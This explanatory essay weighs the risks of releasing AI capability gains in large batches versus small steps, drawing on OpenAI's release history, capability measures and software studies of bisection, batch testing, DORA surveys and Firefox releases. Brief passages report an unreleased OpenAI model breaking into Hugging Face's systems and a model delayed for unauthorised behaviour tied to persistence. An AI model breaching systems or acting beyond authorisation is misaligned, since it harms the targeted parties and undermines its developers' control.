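# Large Batched Releases and Small Incremental Releases of AI Capability: Which Carries More Deployment Risk?

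## What it means to batch or to stagger AI releases

Companies that build large AI models continually improve them and release the improvements to the public. An improvement in what a model can do is a capability gain, whether it comes from new training, new tools or more computation at the moment of use. A company can release each gain soon after it is ready (incremental release) or hold several back and release them together (batching). Whether batching makes deployment riskier is disputed. The argument against it is that when many gains reach users at once, failures are harder to catch and to trace to a cause, and do more damage before anyone stops them. The argument for holding gains back is that every release takes testing effort, and that an early release can give a dangerous ability to people who would misuse it.

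Leading AI companies face this choice now because they have models stronger than those they sell. According to an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measurements on 4 December 2026 that include three unreleased internal models, the latest well above its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had charted results for an unreleased model of its own.

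### Size, audience and timing

A company can decide separately how much to change in one release, who gets it first, and how long to hold it back, but discussions of careful release often treat these as a single choice.

How much changes is the batch size. One can count it in changes or estimate it as an amount of capability gain.

Companies commonly choose the audience for a release in two ways. In a staged rollout, the company gives the same release to a few users first and then to more. In staged access, it gives a model to selected organisations before the public. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI for a form of staged access to GPT-5.6, with the model released customer by customer and officials approving each one, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. This kind of arrangement limits who can use the model but doesn't change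 the size of the step in capability.

Timing is how long a finished capability gain waits before release. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

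A small example keeps the choices apart. Suppose a company finishes gain A in January, gain B in February and gain C in March. It has at least these four plans open to it:

| Plan | What comes out, and when | First audience | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | A in January, B in February, C in March | Everyone | None |
| Incremental, held back | A in March, B in April, C in May | Everyone | Two months |
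| Batched | A, B and C together in March | Everyone | Two months |
| Batched, with staged rollout | A, B and C together in March | 1% of users, then the rest | Two months for the first users |

The two batched plans differ only in who gets the release first. A release to 1% of users still includes all three gains, so if those users run into a fault, the developers have three possible causes to investigate.

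The choices are not wholly independent, because gains that become ready in different months can go out together only if some of them wait. A developer can also hold gains back and still release them one at a time. The plain incremental plan and the batched plan therefore differ in two ways, and a difference in their outcomes could come from either the extra time for testing or the bundling. Comparing the batched plan with the held-back incremental plan comes closer to isolating the effect of batch size.

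Companies can also batch releases without planning to. If a company delays a version for safety reasons, and its next version includes the same gains and more, the delay has merged two releases into one.

### How a model comes to be released, and how to measure a jump

A developer first pretrains a language model to predict a very large body of text. Further training follows, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. This stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The developer then tests the model for safety, lets its own staff use it (internal deployment), and releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this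 path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model can move to the next stage, according to a Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

New gains can enter at several points on this path. A developer may pretrain a fresh model, or give an old one more reinforcement learning, or leave the training alone and add tools. A single release can therefore bundle several gains even when the company thinks of it as one model. Since such gains do not come in units that anyone can count, observers look instead at the capability jump, the difference in measured ability between one public model and the next from the same developer. Three measures are in common use:

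- A combined benchmark index merges the results of many standard tests into one number. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress; in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on it, level with Claude Fable 5.1, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief*.
- A task time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, where length means the time that human testers took over the same tasks. The evaluation organisation METR maintains the main series.
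- Pretraining loss is the error a model makes in predicting text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Lower is better.

The measures can give very different sizes for the same step. Anthropic has published loss figures alongside scores on its own capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but index scores of 127 and 142.5, so o1 was a step forward by the index and not by loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149), so the model with the better pretraining was weaker overall. This happens because loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, which Kaplan counts among its drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. An index is therefore the better guide to what a release brings to users.

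The same figures illustrate how batching makes a jump larger. The public models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index. Users therefore saw a gain of three points and then a gain of seven. If Anthropic had not released 3.6, they would have seen a single gain of ten. The total is the same either way, and the question is whether ten points at once carry more risk than three and then seven.

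An index averages across abilities, so a model can gain a great deal in one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, while its overall score moves only a little. Time horizons also have limits. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had to add more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. Models kept improving at coding but did worse where the work called for judgement; when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Any figure for a capability jump therefore covers only some abilities.

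### The doctrine of incremental release

OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps goes back to GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest size. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company feared that people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Quality tended to rise with size, so a staggered schedule let the researchers study a smaller model in public use before deciding whether to release a larger one. Each later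 version was two or three times the size of the one before, while the largest was twelve times the size of the smallest.

OpenAI also made these choices separately when it released GPT-2. It held back the larger sizes without bundling them into one release, and it varied who had access on a different schedule. Four universities and institutes studied topics such as terrorist misuse and the detection of machine-written text. Some received the model under a legal agreement, and others used the larger versions through a secure interface. In May, OpenAI also published sample outputs from all four sizes so that people building detectors could practise on text from models that were not yet out.

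The GPT-2 episode is weak evidence for small steps. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found talk of misuse but very little sign of anyone carrying it out, though they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. With so little observed harm, we cannot tell from this case whether releasing a model in four steps catches harm sooner than releasing it in one. The delay could also limit access only for a time. Students outside OpenAI replicated GPT-2 during the nine months, and one group published a similar model.

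OpenAI turned the practice into a general principle in a 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Experience with weaker systems would also reduce the number of situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance if deployment empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race.

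Two years later, in 2025, OpenAI gave a bolder justification for the principle, by then called iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two views of progress. If AGI arrives in one discontinuous leap, developers can only practise for that moment, and they should treat today's systems with caution disproportionate to their power. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and then "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, and gave GPT-2 as an example of its earlier thinking.

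Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to this retelling (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI put the model out incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and none of its caution rested on the idea that AGI would arrive in a leap. He feared that the retelling set up a burden of proof under which a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back, and will "otherwise, just keep shipping".

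The record from 2019 favours Brundage. In their paper, Solaiman and colleagues named ordinary abuses of a text generator as the dangers, and described a plan to use findings from the smaller models in handling the larger ones. Brundage is the paper's second author, so it is not independent evidence, but it was written at the time of the decision, before the dispute. The dispute also has practical implications, since OpenAI's reading of GPT-2 suggests that companies should release sooner, while Brundage's treats holding a model back between steps as part of iterative deployment from the start.

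Another objection concerns batch size. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this was practical for OpenAI, since some of its new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. If Trager is right, lessons from one system carry over to the next only to the extent that the two are alike, so the doctrine holds only if a company keeps successive systems similar, which it may fail to do. OpenAI conceded part of this in the same 2025 statement, where it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

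The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported iterative deployment for the models of the day but warned that some new models bring a sudden change, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. GPT-4 and o1 were among the plausible past cases. Releasing in steps is therefore worthwhile only if the company uses it in part to find out when to stop. The post also separates models that stay on the company's servers, which it can withdraw, from models that anyone can download. Small steps matter more for downloadable models because the company cannot withdraw them. GPT-2 was downloadable, and its critics had wanted the full version released at once.

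OpenAI's position has since moved. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI still expected society to find ways to "co-evolve with the technology", but it also asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The question became concrete in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI presented new safeguards as a guide to the pace of development. It paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and began to rewrite the framework it uses to decide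 whether a model is too dangerous to release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. November's *Managing frontier AI risk* put reviews between the stages of a model's life. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted laboratories to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

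This approach still proceeds in steps, but it now puts more emphasis on what a company must show before a release than on what it learns afterwards. Some of the learning from use now takes place among staff. 日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI watches a model's behaviour in its employees' real work and uses what it finds when deciding on release. The steps now also cover training and internal use, so a company could take many small, well-reviewed steps internally and still present the public with one large jump.

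### How batch size could affect risk

A larger batch could raise risk in some ways and lower it in others. Changes released together can interact, so a batch may have faults that none of its parts has alone. When something fails, a larger batch leaves more changes to check, which slows attribution (finding the change responsible). Rollback (returning users to the previous version) also takes more away from users, because they lose the good changes along with the bad one.

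The need for testing, however, favors large releases. A company with a fixed number of testers can examine one large release more thoroughly than ten small ones. Small releases can also add up to a dangerous ability even though none of them seemed big enough to need a full review.

A large jump in capability leaves users and those who defend computer systems less time to adjust. Gains that the company holds back build up into an overhang, a stock of unreleased capability that can take effect suddenly. Meanwhile, the company's own staff can use these gains, including to work on the next model, before anyone outside has had a chance to find their faults.

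## How bundling changes affects the number of faults and the work of tracing them

Ordinary software is a good place to start, because developers can count the changes in a release and remove each one individually. Suppose a team makes n changes to a program, and each independently has probability p of containing a fault. The expected number of faults is then np, whether the team ships the changes together or separately.

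Grouping does affect how many releases contain a fault. If each of n changes independently has a fault with probability p, all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so a bundle of all n has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 changes and a 2% chance of a fault in each, the expected number of faults is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 however the changes are grouped. A single bundle has a 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33% chance of being faulty, while each of 20 separate releases has a 2% chance.

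Bundling doesn't by itself create more independent faults, though it does make a fault harder to deal with. A team that ships its changes singly makes 20 releases, and the chance that at least one of them is faulty is also 33%. Bundling even slightly lowers the average number of faulty releases, from 0.4 to 0.33, because two or more faults sometimes land in the same bundle (a 6% chance here).

The table compares the two plans for the same 20 changes. It assumes that the team finishes one change a day, that only one change has a fault, and that a team releasing changes one at a time notices the fault before its next release.

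| | One bundle of 20 | 20 single releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faults in total | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a given release is faulty | 33% | 2% |
| Suspects when a release fails | 20 | 1 |
| Pairs of changes that first meet in one release | 190 | At most 19 |
| Good changes that a rollback withdraws | 19 | 0 |
| Average wait before a change reaches users | 9.5 days | None |

The table includes a row on pairs because some faults arise only when two changes interact. Twenty changes make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and in a bundle all of them reach users at once. When changes ship singly, the newest can pair with at most 19 earlier ones. The pairs still add up to 190 over the whole series, so bundling doesn't create more of these faults either. But a team that ships singly already knows one of the two changes involved. If release 12 breaks something that worked the day before, change 12 is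 involved and there are only 11 possible partners. Most pairs never interact, so 190 is the number of pairs that could cause a fault, not the number expected to. Bundling can also prevent some of these faults from reaching users, for instance if change 15 rewrites the code in which changes 3 and 9 would have conflicted.

Bundling also delays the discovery of faults. The first change waits 19 days for the bundle to ship, and a fault that only real use would reveal stays hidden all that time. Users aren't affected in the meantime, but developers keep building on the faulty change. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) describe how slow diagnosis at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can let a fault spread through later changes that depend on the faulty one, making it harder to withdraw.

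Releasing changes one at a time makes faults easier to trace only if someone notices them quickly. The cause could be any change released between the last time the program was known to work and the first time someone saw it fail. If a team releases one change a day and a fault takes two weeks to show, the team has about 14 changes to check, and rolling back to the last good version also withdraws the changes released after the faulty one.

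### Bisection and delta debugging

Tracing a fault among 20 suspect changes usually takes less than 20 times the work of checking one, because developers rarely check them one at a time. They usually use bisection. They line up the versions in the order the changes went in, from a working version to a broken one, and test the version in the middle. If it fails, the fault came in at or before that point. If it works, the fault came in later. Each test rules out about half of the remaining changes, so the count falls from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, and five tests are enough.

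With bisection, doubling the bundle adds only one more test. The manual for Git, a widely used program for recording versions of code, gives an example in which 675 versions are left to check and the search should take roughly ten steps. So where bisection works, tracing a fault in a large bundle takes only modestly more work than in a small one.

Plain bisection looks for one change that breaks the program and leaves it broken. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, presented a more general search called delta debugging, which also finds combinations of changes. It splits the changes into two halves and applies each half alone to the old, working version. If one half fails, the search continues inside it. If both halves work, the failure must come from a combination of changes from both halves, so the algorithm searches each half in turn with all of the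 other half applied. In Zeller's examples with eight changes, the search takes five tests to find a single bad change, seven to find a bad pair, and 14 if the failure needs all eight changes together.

Zeller could guarantee the smallest possible answer only under certain conditions:

- Adding more changes to a failing combination never makes it work again (monotony).
- Only one set of changes causes the failure, and not two unrelated sets (unambiguity).
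- Every combination of changes gives a program that developers can build and test (consistency).

Consistency causes the most trouble in practice. If a change relies on an earlier one that the algorithm has left out, the program may not build, and the test then produces no result. Zeller's extended algorithm responds by trying smaller groups, which stay closer to the versions known to work but require more tests. According to *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000), a later version of the method needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst for n changes. For 20 changes, that is between about five tests and 460. If each change depends on all the earlier ones, most combinations are ruled out in advance and the method reduces to ordinary bisection.

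Zeller's main case was a real bundled release. Version 4.17 of GDB, a tool for examining running programs, differed from version 4.16 by 178,000 lines and no longer worked properly with DDD, Zeller's graphical front end for it. Zeller had no record of the individual changes, so software cut the difference into 8,721 pieces. Each rebuild of GDB took about six minutes, and testing the pieces one by one would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging found the cause in 470 tests over 48 hours. When Zeller grouped the pieces by directory, file and shared names, the search fell to 289 tests and 20 hours. The fault came from a change to a single line of text, which made GDB print "Argument list" instead of "Arguments", and DDD could not interpret it.

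In the other case, DDD itself began to crash after an update of 116 changes, and this time Zeller had an archive that recorded each change with its date. A search that ignored the dates took 31 tests, while one that used them took 12 and finished in under an hour. We can't infer how often the method succeeds from two cases chosen by its inventor. They do suggest that a good record of changes makes a large bundle much easier to search, and a team can record its changes separately even if it ships them together.

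### What the search needs

Cleve and Zeller define a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. So to prove that a change caused a failure, developers have to remove the change and run the program again. That requires changes they can separate, a test that gives the same result each time, and a way to rebuild the program with little time and computing power. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, but a trained language model mostly does not, because its gains are hard to remove one by one.

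Even in software, tests can be flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at Google in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*. Engineers there submit changes one at a time, but the company can't feasibly run every test on every change. It tests selected versions instead, so a failure could usually have come from any of several changes. Of 13,600 test failures in the study, about 40% had no culprit because the test had failed by chance. A chance failure during bisection can also send the search into the wrong half of the suspected changes, and plain bisection never goes back.

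The obvious remedy is to repeat each failing test, but this can take many runs. If a test fails by chance 20% of the time, developers need about six extra runs to cut the risk of mistaking a chance failure for a real one to one in 10,000. Henderson and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer runs. It assigns each suspected change a probability of being the culprit, and also assigns a probability to there being no culprit. After each test, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 suspects start out equally likely, the test has a 20% chance failure rate, and version 10 fails. The first ten suspects are now five times as likely as the last ten to include the culprit, but the last ten are not ruled out. A pass rules out every suspect up to the tested version, because Google treats passes as reliable. The next test is run on the version where the running total of the probabilities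 reaches one half.

When there was a real culprit, plain bisection identified it about 96.1% of the time and the new method about 97.5%. The gap was much wider when the test had failed by chance. The comparison may favor the new method somewhat, because Google collected the failures using its own version of that method and then checked them by rerunning the tests many times. Still, the result for plain bisection is encouraging for ordinary software, since even this simple search is nearly always right when the fault is real and the test is mostly reliable.

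Bisection can be slow on large systems. According to *Fonte* (2022), a single step on the database system SAP HANA can take several hours because developers have to compile, install and test it each time. A form of bisection weighted by how likely each change is to be at fault shortened the search in 18 of 23 failed batches from the summer of 2022 and lengthened it in three. SAP's developers expected it to save 32% of the steps.

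When a batch fails, Mozilla tests all the commits (individual recorded changes) in it at the same time, which it calls backfilling. This uses more machine time than bisection but is faster. Sayedsalehi and colleagues report averages of 99 minutes to build Firefox and 20 minutes to run a performance test. At those speeds, five steps of bisection would take about ten hours, while 20 tests in parallel would take about two if enough machines were free.

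Some of Google's larger tests run for hours and cover thousands of changes, so even bisection is too slow. Engineers there instead rank the suspect changes by how many files each one touches and how closely it is connected to the failing test. *Software Batch Testing to Reduce Build Test Executions* (Beheshtian, 2020) recounts a trial by Ziftci and Reardon on 140 Google projects, in which the culprit was among the top five suspects 82% of the time. This shortlist is useful, but developers still had to look beyond it in roughly one case in five.

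### Evidence from batch testing

Most measurements of these costs come from continuous integration, in which developers merge their changes into shared code many times a day and software tests the result automatically. To save machine time, many companies test several changes in one run. This batch testing is different from a bundled release. A fault that turns up in it has usually not reached any customer, and the studies count test runs and hours, not harm. (Field studies of release size, which come closer to the question, are the subject of the next section.)

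In the example of 20 changes, testing each change separately takes 20 runs, while testing them together takes about four on average. The batch needs only one run if it passes, which happens two times in three, and around nine more if it fails and a single change caused the failure.

Such a batch takes nine tests, rather than the five of ordinary bisection, because its changes may have no fixed order and more than one may be faulty. Developers therefore have to test both halves at each split, so a failing batch of n changes with a single culprit takes 2 log₂ n + 1 tests. The formula comes from *Bisecting Commits and Modeling Commit Risk during Testing* (Najafi, Rigby and Shang, 2019), which simulated batches of one to 20 commits with nine months of data from three projects at Ericsson, the telecommunications company. The data covered about 14,000 commits. The share that broke a test was 6.8%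 in project A, 8.6% in project B and 2.8% in project C.

Project C had the fewest faults, and testing its commits in batches of nine took 72% fewer test runs than testing each one alone. Projects A and B could save about half at most. But when Najafi and colleagues allowed for flaky tests, the savings fell to 7% for A, 14% for B and 41% for C, and the best batch size was two for A and four for B and C. A larger batch is more likely to include at least one chance failure, and each such failure triggers a search for a faulty commit that doesn't exist.

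The Ericsson figures can also be used to test the assumption that faults are independent. At a batch size of four, Najafi and colleagues report two or more culprits in 25% of batches for project B and 6% for project C, presumably counting only batches that failed. If faults were independent, the fault rates would give about 13% and 4%. Faults seem to cluster, perhaps because related changes arrive together. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of faults, np. It makes a bundle somewhat less likely to be faulty than the formula suggests, but a faulty bundle is more likely to contain several faults.

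Beheshtian repeated the exercise on nine open-source projects in which between 7% and 22% of builds failed. Batch testing with bisection saved 46% of the runs on average. Stopping bisection at groups of four and testing each change separately raised the savings to 50%, because bisecting four changes takes at least as many runs. Using the same method, batches of two gave 72% of the largest possible saving, and batches of four gave 93%. *Software Batch Testing to Save Build Test Resources*, the published version by Beheshtian, Bavand and Rigby, reports that simple batch testing also gave developers their results sooner and let no extra faults through.

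These results are evidence against very large batches, but also against the idea that one change at a time is always best. The clearest warning about single changes comes from a simulation in which Sayedsalehi and colleagues replayed past Firefox commits with a realistic number of test machines. They compared Mozilla's present practice with several alternatives, including two that use a language model to estimate how risky each commit is. Under these two policies, a batch closes when its combined risk gets too high. If the risks are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance that the batch contains a fault is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each change. The cheaper of the two policies in the table adds the risks instead. Both also count a commit as riskier the longer it has waited.

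| Policy | Test runs | Average hours to find the culprit | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit alone, all tests | 12,636,342 | 3,118.0 | 6,749.2 |
| Mozilla's present practice | 387,422 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Batches of a fixed size | 199,156 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Batches by risk and waiting time | 404,939 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| The same, with risks added up | 261,924 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

Testing every commit alone was the slowest way to find a fault, at more than four months on average, because tests piled up faster than the machines could run them. Part of that gap isn't due to batch size, since Mozilla's present practice also skips many of the tests on any given commit. Fixed-size batches are a fairer comparison for the risk-based ones because both run the full set of tests. The policy with the shortest delays used twice as many test runs as fixed-size batches and found the culprit about two and a half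 hours sooner. The policy of adding up the risks kept most of that improvement with far fewer runs. However, the test period contained only 15 faulty commits, so a few more could change the order of the closer results.

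## What software studies found about release size and frequency

Unlike test logs and simulations, field studies of real releases include the people who use the software. The largest series of these studies comes from DORA, a research programme within Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Its best-known finding is that the teams that release most often also have the fewest failed releases.

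### The DORA surveys

DORA asks teams how often they deploy (put changes into use), how long a change takes to be deployed, what share of deployments fail, and how long recovery takes. A deployment counts as a failure if it causes a problem in use that requires an immediate fix or rollback, which excludes problems caught earlier in testing.

DORA (2024) sorted the answers by cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents who answer alike. Four groups emerged:

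| Group | Share of respondents | Deploys | Deployments that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Several times a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 22% | Once a day to once a week | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | 35% | Once a week to once a month | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | 25% | Once a month to once in six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The bottom group's failure rate is eight times the top group's. But the medium group, which deploys less often than the high group, has half the high group's failure rate. DORA called the faster of these two groups "high", but acknowledged that whether speed or stability matters more depends on the application and its users.

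The eightfold gap also depends on DORA's use of a failure rate per deployment, which rises with the number of changes in each deployment even if every change is equally safe. Suppose an elite team ships one change at a time and 5% of its changes are faulty. If another team has the same fault rate but ships ten changes at a time, and faults are independent, 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of its deployments will contain a fault, which is the low group's figure. Bundling ten changes would therefore be enough to produce the whole gap. A team that deploys every few months probably bundles far more than ten. At 60 changes per deployment, a 40% failure rate would mean that fewer than 1% of the low group's changes are faulty, making them safer than the elite group's.

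An elite team that deploys three times each working day makes about 750 deployments a year, and at a 5% failure rate, about 38 of them fail. A low-performing team that deploys once a quarter has 1.6 failures a year on average. But the elite team recovers from each failure in under an hour, so it spends less than 38 hours a year recovering, while the low-performing team needs at least a week each time, or at least about 270 hours a year. Recovery time is better evidence for small releases than the failure rate is, because bundling changes raises the chance that a release fails even if each change is no riskier, but doesn't automatically lengthen recovery. Recovery time doesn't measure how many users a failure affected, or how badly.

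We cannot infer from these findings what would happen if a given team changed its habits. Good automated tests, for example, can let a team release often and also reduce its failures. DORA itself observes that an organisation can almost never change only one thing at a time. DORA also forms the groups from the same answers it then uses to describe them, so some difference between the groups is built in. The answers are also self-reported. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, an analysis by a firm whose clients include Google, doubts that employees can judge some of the newer measures accurately, or that they would tell an employer their own effectiveness was slipping. Stephens also notes that the failure rate had long fitted poorly with DORA's other measures. In 2024 DORA paired it with a second measure, the share of deployments made only to repair a fault in live software.

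DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) replaced the four groups with seven team profiles, drawn from nearly 5,000 respondents. Two profiles, which together cover 40% of respondents, are both fast and stable, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth". Another profile, "stable and methodical", covers the 15% of respondents whose teams release slowly and have few failures. So both fast and slow teams can be stable. DORA also cites its "high impact, low cadence" teams as a warning about speed without stability, although it describes those teams as both slow and unstable.

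### AI-assisted coding and the batch-size explanation

The spread of AI coding tools offered a partial test of the effect of release size, since the tools let developers produce more code at once. In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI had slightly lower delivery throughput and stability. OpsLevel's *TL;DR*, a software vendor's summary of the results, gives drops of 1.5% in throughput and 7.2% in stability. Laura Tacho, writing for the developer-analytics company DX, attributes the declines to larger batches rather than to bad AI-written code. She argues that developers with AI tools put more code into each change, and that larger changes are more likely to break something.

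The explanation is plausible, but it requires both that AI use makes changes larger and that the larger changes cause the extra failures, and the survey result establishes neither. OpsLevel says only that teams using AI "may be" making larger changes. Developers might also review machine-written code less carefully or understand it less well, and either would reduce stability at any batch size.

In the 2025 survey, AI use was associated with higher throughput, reversing the 2024 result, but still with more instability. Respondents who used more AI also reported better code. If they are right, the extra failures must come from something other than code quality, such as the way teams assemble and ship the code, which fits Tacho's account. The results are equally consistent with developers overrating the code that AI writes for them.

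On its page about working in small batches, DORA recommends the practice as a "critical countermeasure" to instability from AI, but the effects it reports there are on other outcomes. Small batches strengthened the link between AI use and product performance, and changed AI's effect on friction at work from neutral to beneficial. DORA gives no comparable figure for failures, so its advice on stability goes beyond the results it reports. It also describes a mistake relevant to batched AI releases, which is doing the work in small pieces and then regrouping them before testing or release.

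Newer figures point the same way but are weaker evidence. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI, gives a modelled failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. The counting problem applies here too, since deployments about a fifth larger would produce that rise with no change in quality. The post also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60% and incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) by 242%. Together, those two figures would mean that the number of pull requests fell by about half while teams were supposedly producing more. They presumably come from different samples or averages, so neither is strong evidence.

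Automated records would avoid the weaknesses of surveys. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, analysed more than 28 million automated build and test runs on the service that their employer, CircleCI, sells. Average throughput rose 59%, but nearly all of the gain went to the top teams, and fewer teams turned their extra code into software that reached customers. These results show a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it, but they don't isolate the effect of release size.

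### Firefox's move to a six-week cycle

A before-and-after study of one product avoids many of the differences between teams. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year, with minor versions in between. It then moved to a major version every six weeks. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared crash reports and the bugs linked to them for versions released in 2010 and 2011.

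They divided the bugs reported after each release by the number of days until the next one, because a version that people use for longer collects more reports. On that measure the two periods did not differ significantly (p = 0.3), and neither did the median number of crashes per day (p = 0.73). Three other results did differ:

- Under rapid releases, Firefox crashed sooner after the user started it. The median running time before a crash was 360 seconds, against 660 before.
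- Developers fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16.
- They fixed a smaller share of them. Almost every version from the older period had at least half of its reported bugs fixed, and no rapid version did.

The second and third results are connected. One of the two Mozilla engineers who commented on the findings explained that developers used to handle easy and hard bugs in the same long cycle, but now postponed the hard ones to later versions. The fixing time covers only fixed bugs, so leaving the hard ones open lowers the median. Some of the improvement from 16 days to 6 is probably real, but the study doesn't show how much.

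The earlier crashes are also hard to interpret. One engineer attributed them largely to an overhaul of the program around Firefox 4, which roughly coincided with the new schedule. The other suspected that the cause was merging changes developers had made separately. Mozilla had some 30 experimental branches active at once, and each could pass its own tests but still conflict with the others when merged. Smaller releases do not prevent such conflicts if the branches have diverged for long enough before developers merge them.

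The study is also a weaker test of release size than its title suggests. The older group contains two major versions and 23 minor ones, which came out about four weeks apart and mostly fixed bugs. The rapid group contains five major versions and six minor ones. Khomh and colleagues found that a rapid major version added about as much new code as an old minor version. The study therefore mostly compares small releases with other small releases, and its finding of "no significant difference" is little evidence about the yearly bundles. With so few versions, the tests could also have missed a moderate difference.

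Da Costa and colleagues examined 72,114 Firefox issue reports from before and after the switch to rapid releases. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) summarises their finding that developers resolved issues faster under rapid releases but took longer to integrate the fixes into a version. As a result, users did not get the fixes any sooner, according to *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), another study of Firefox. This is the clearest result against the usual case for small releases. Releasing every six weeks shortens the wait for the next version, but a fix that misses several versions can still reach users late.

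Rapid releases also changed how Firefox was tested. Khomh and colleagues report that the number of volunteers running its manual tests fell from more than a thousand to about thirty. Those who remained ran a narrower set of tests on fewer platforms, though they covered those platforms more thoroughly. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues describe the general difficulty as having less time to test and fix bugs in each cycle. Mozilla could compensate with automated tests and many people willing to try unfinished versions. One of the engineers advised small projects to consider whether they could get enough testing done in a short cycle.

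### Facebook and OANDA

Some companies go much further and release each change as soon as it passes its tests, a practice called continuous deployment. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes two such companies, where several of the researchers worked. Facebook's records covered more than a million submitted changes from 2008 to 2014. The average update changed 92 lines of code, and the median update changed 33.

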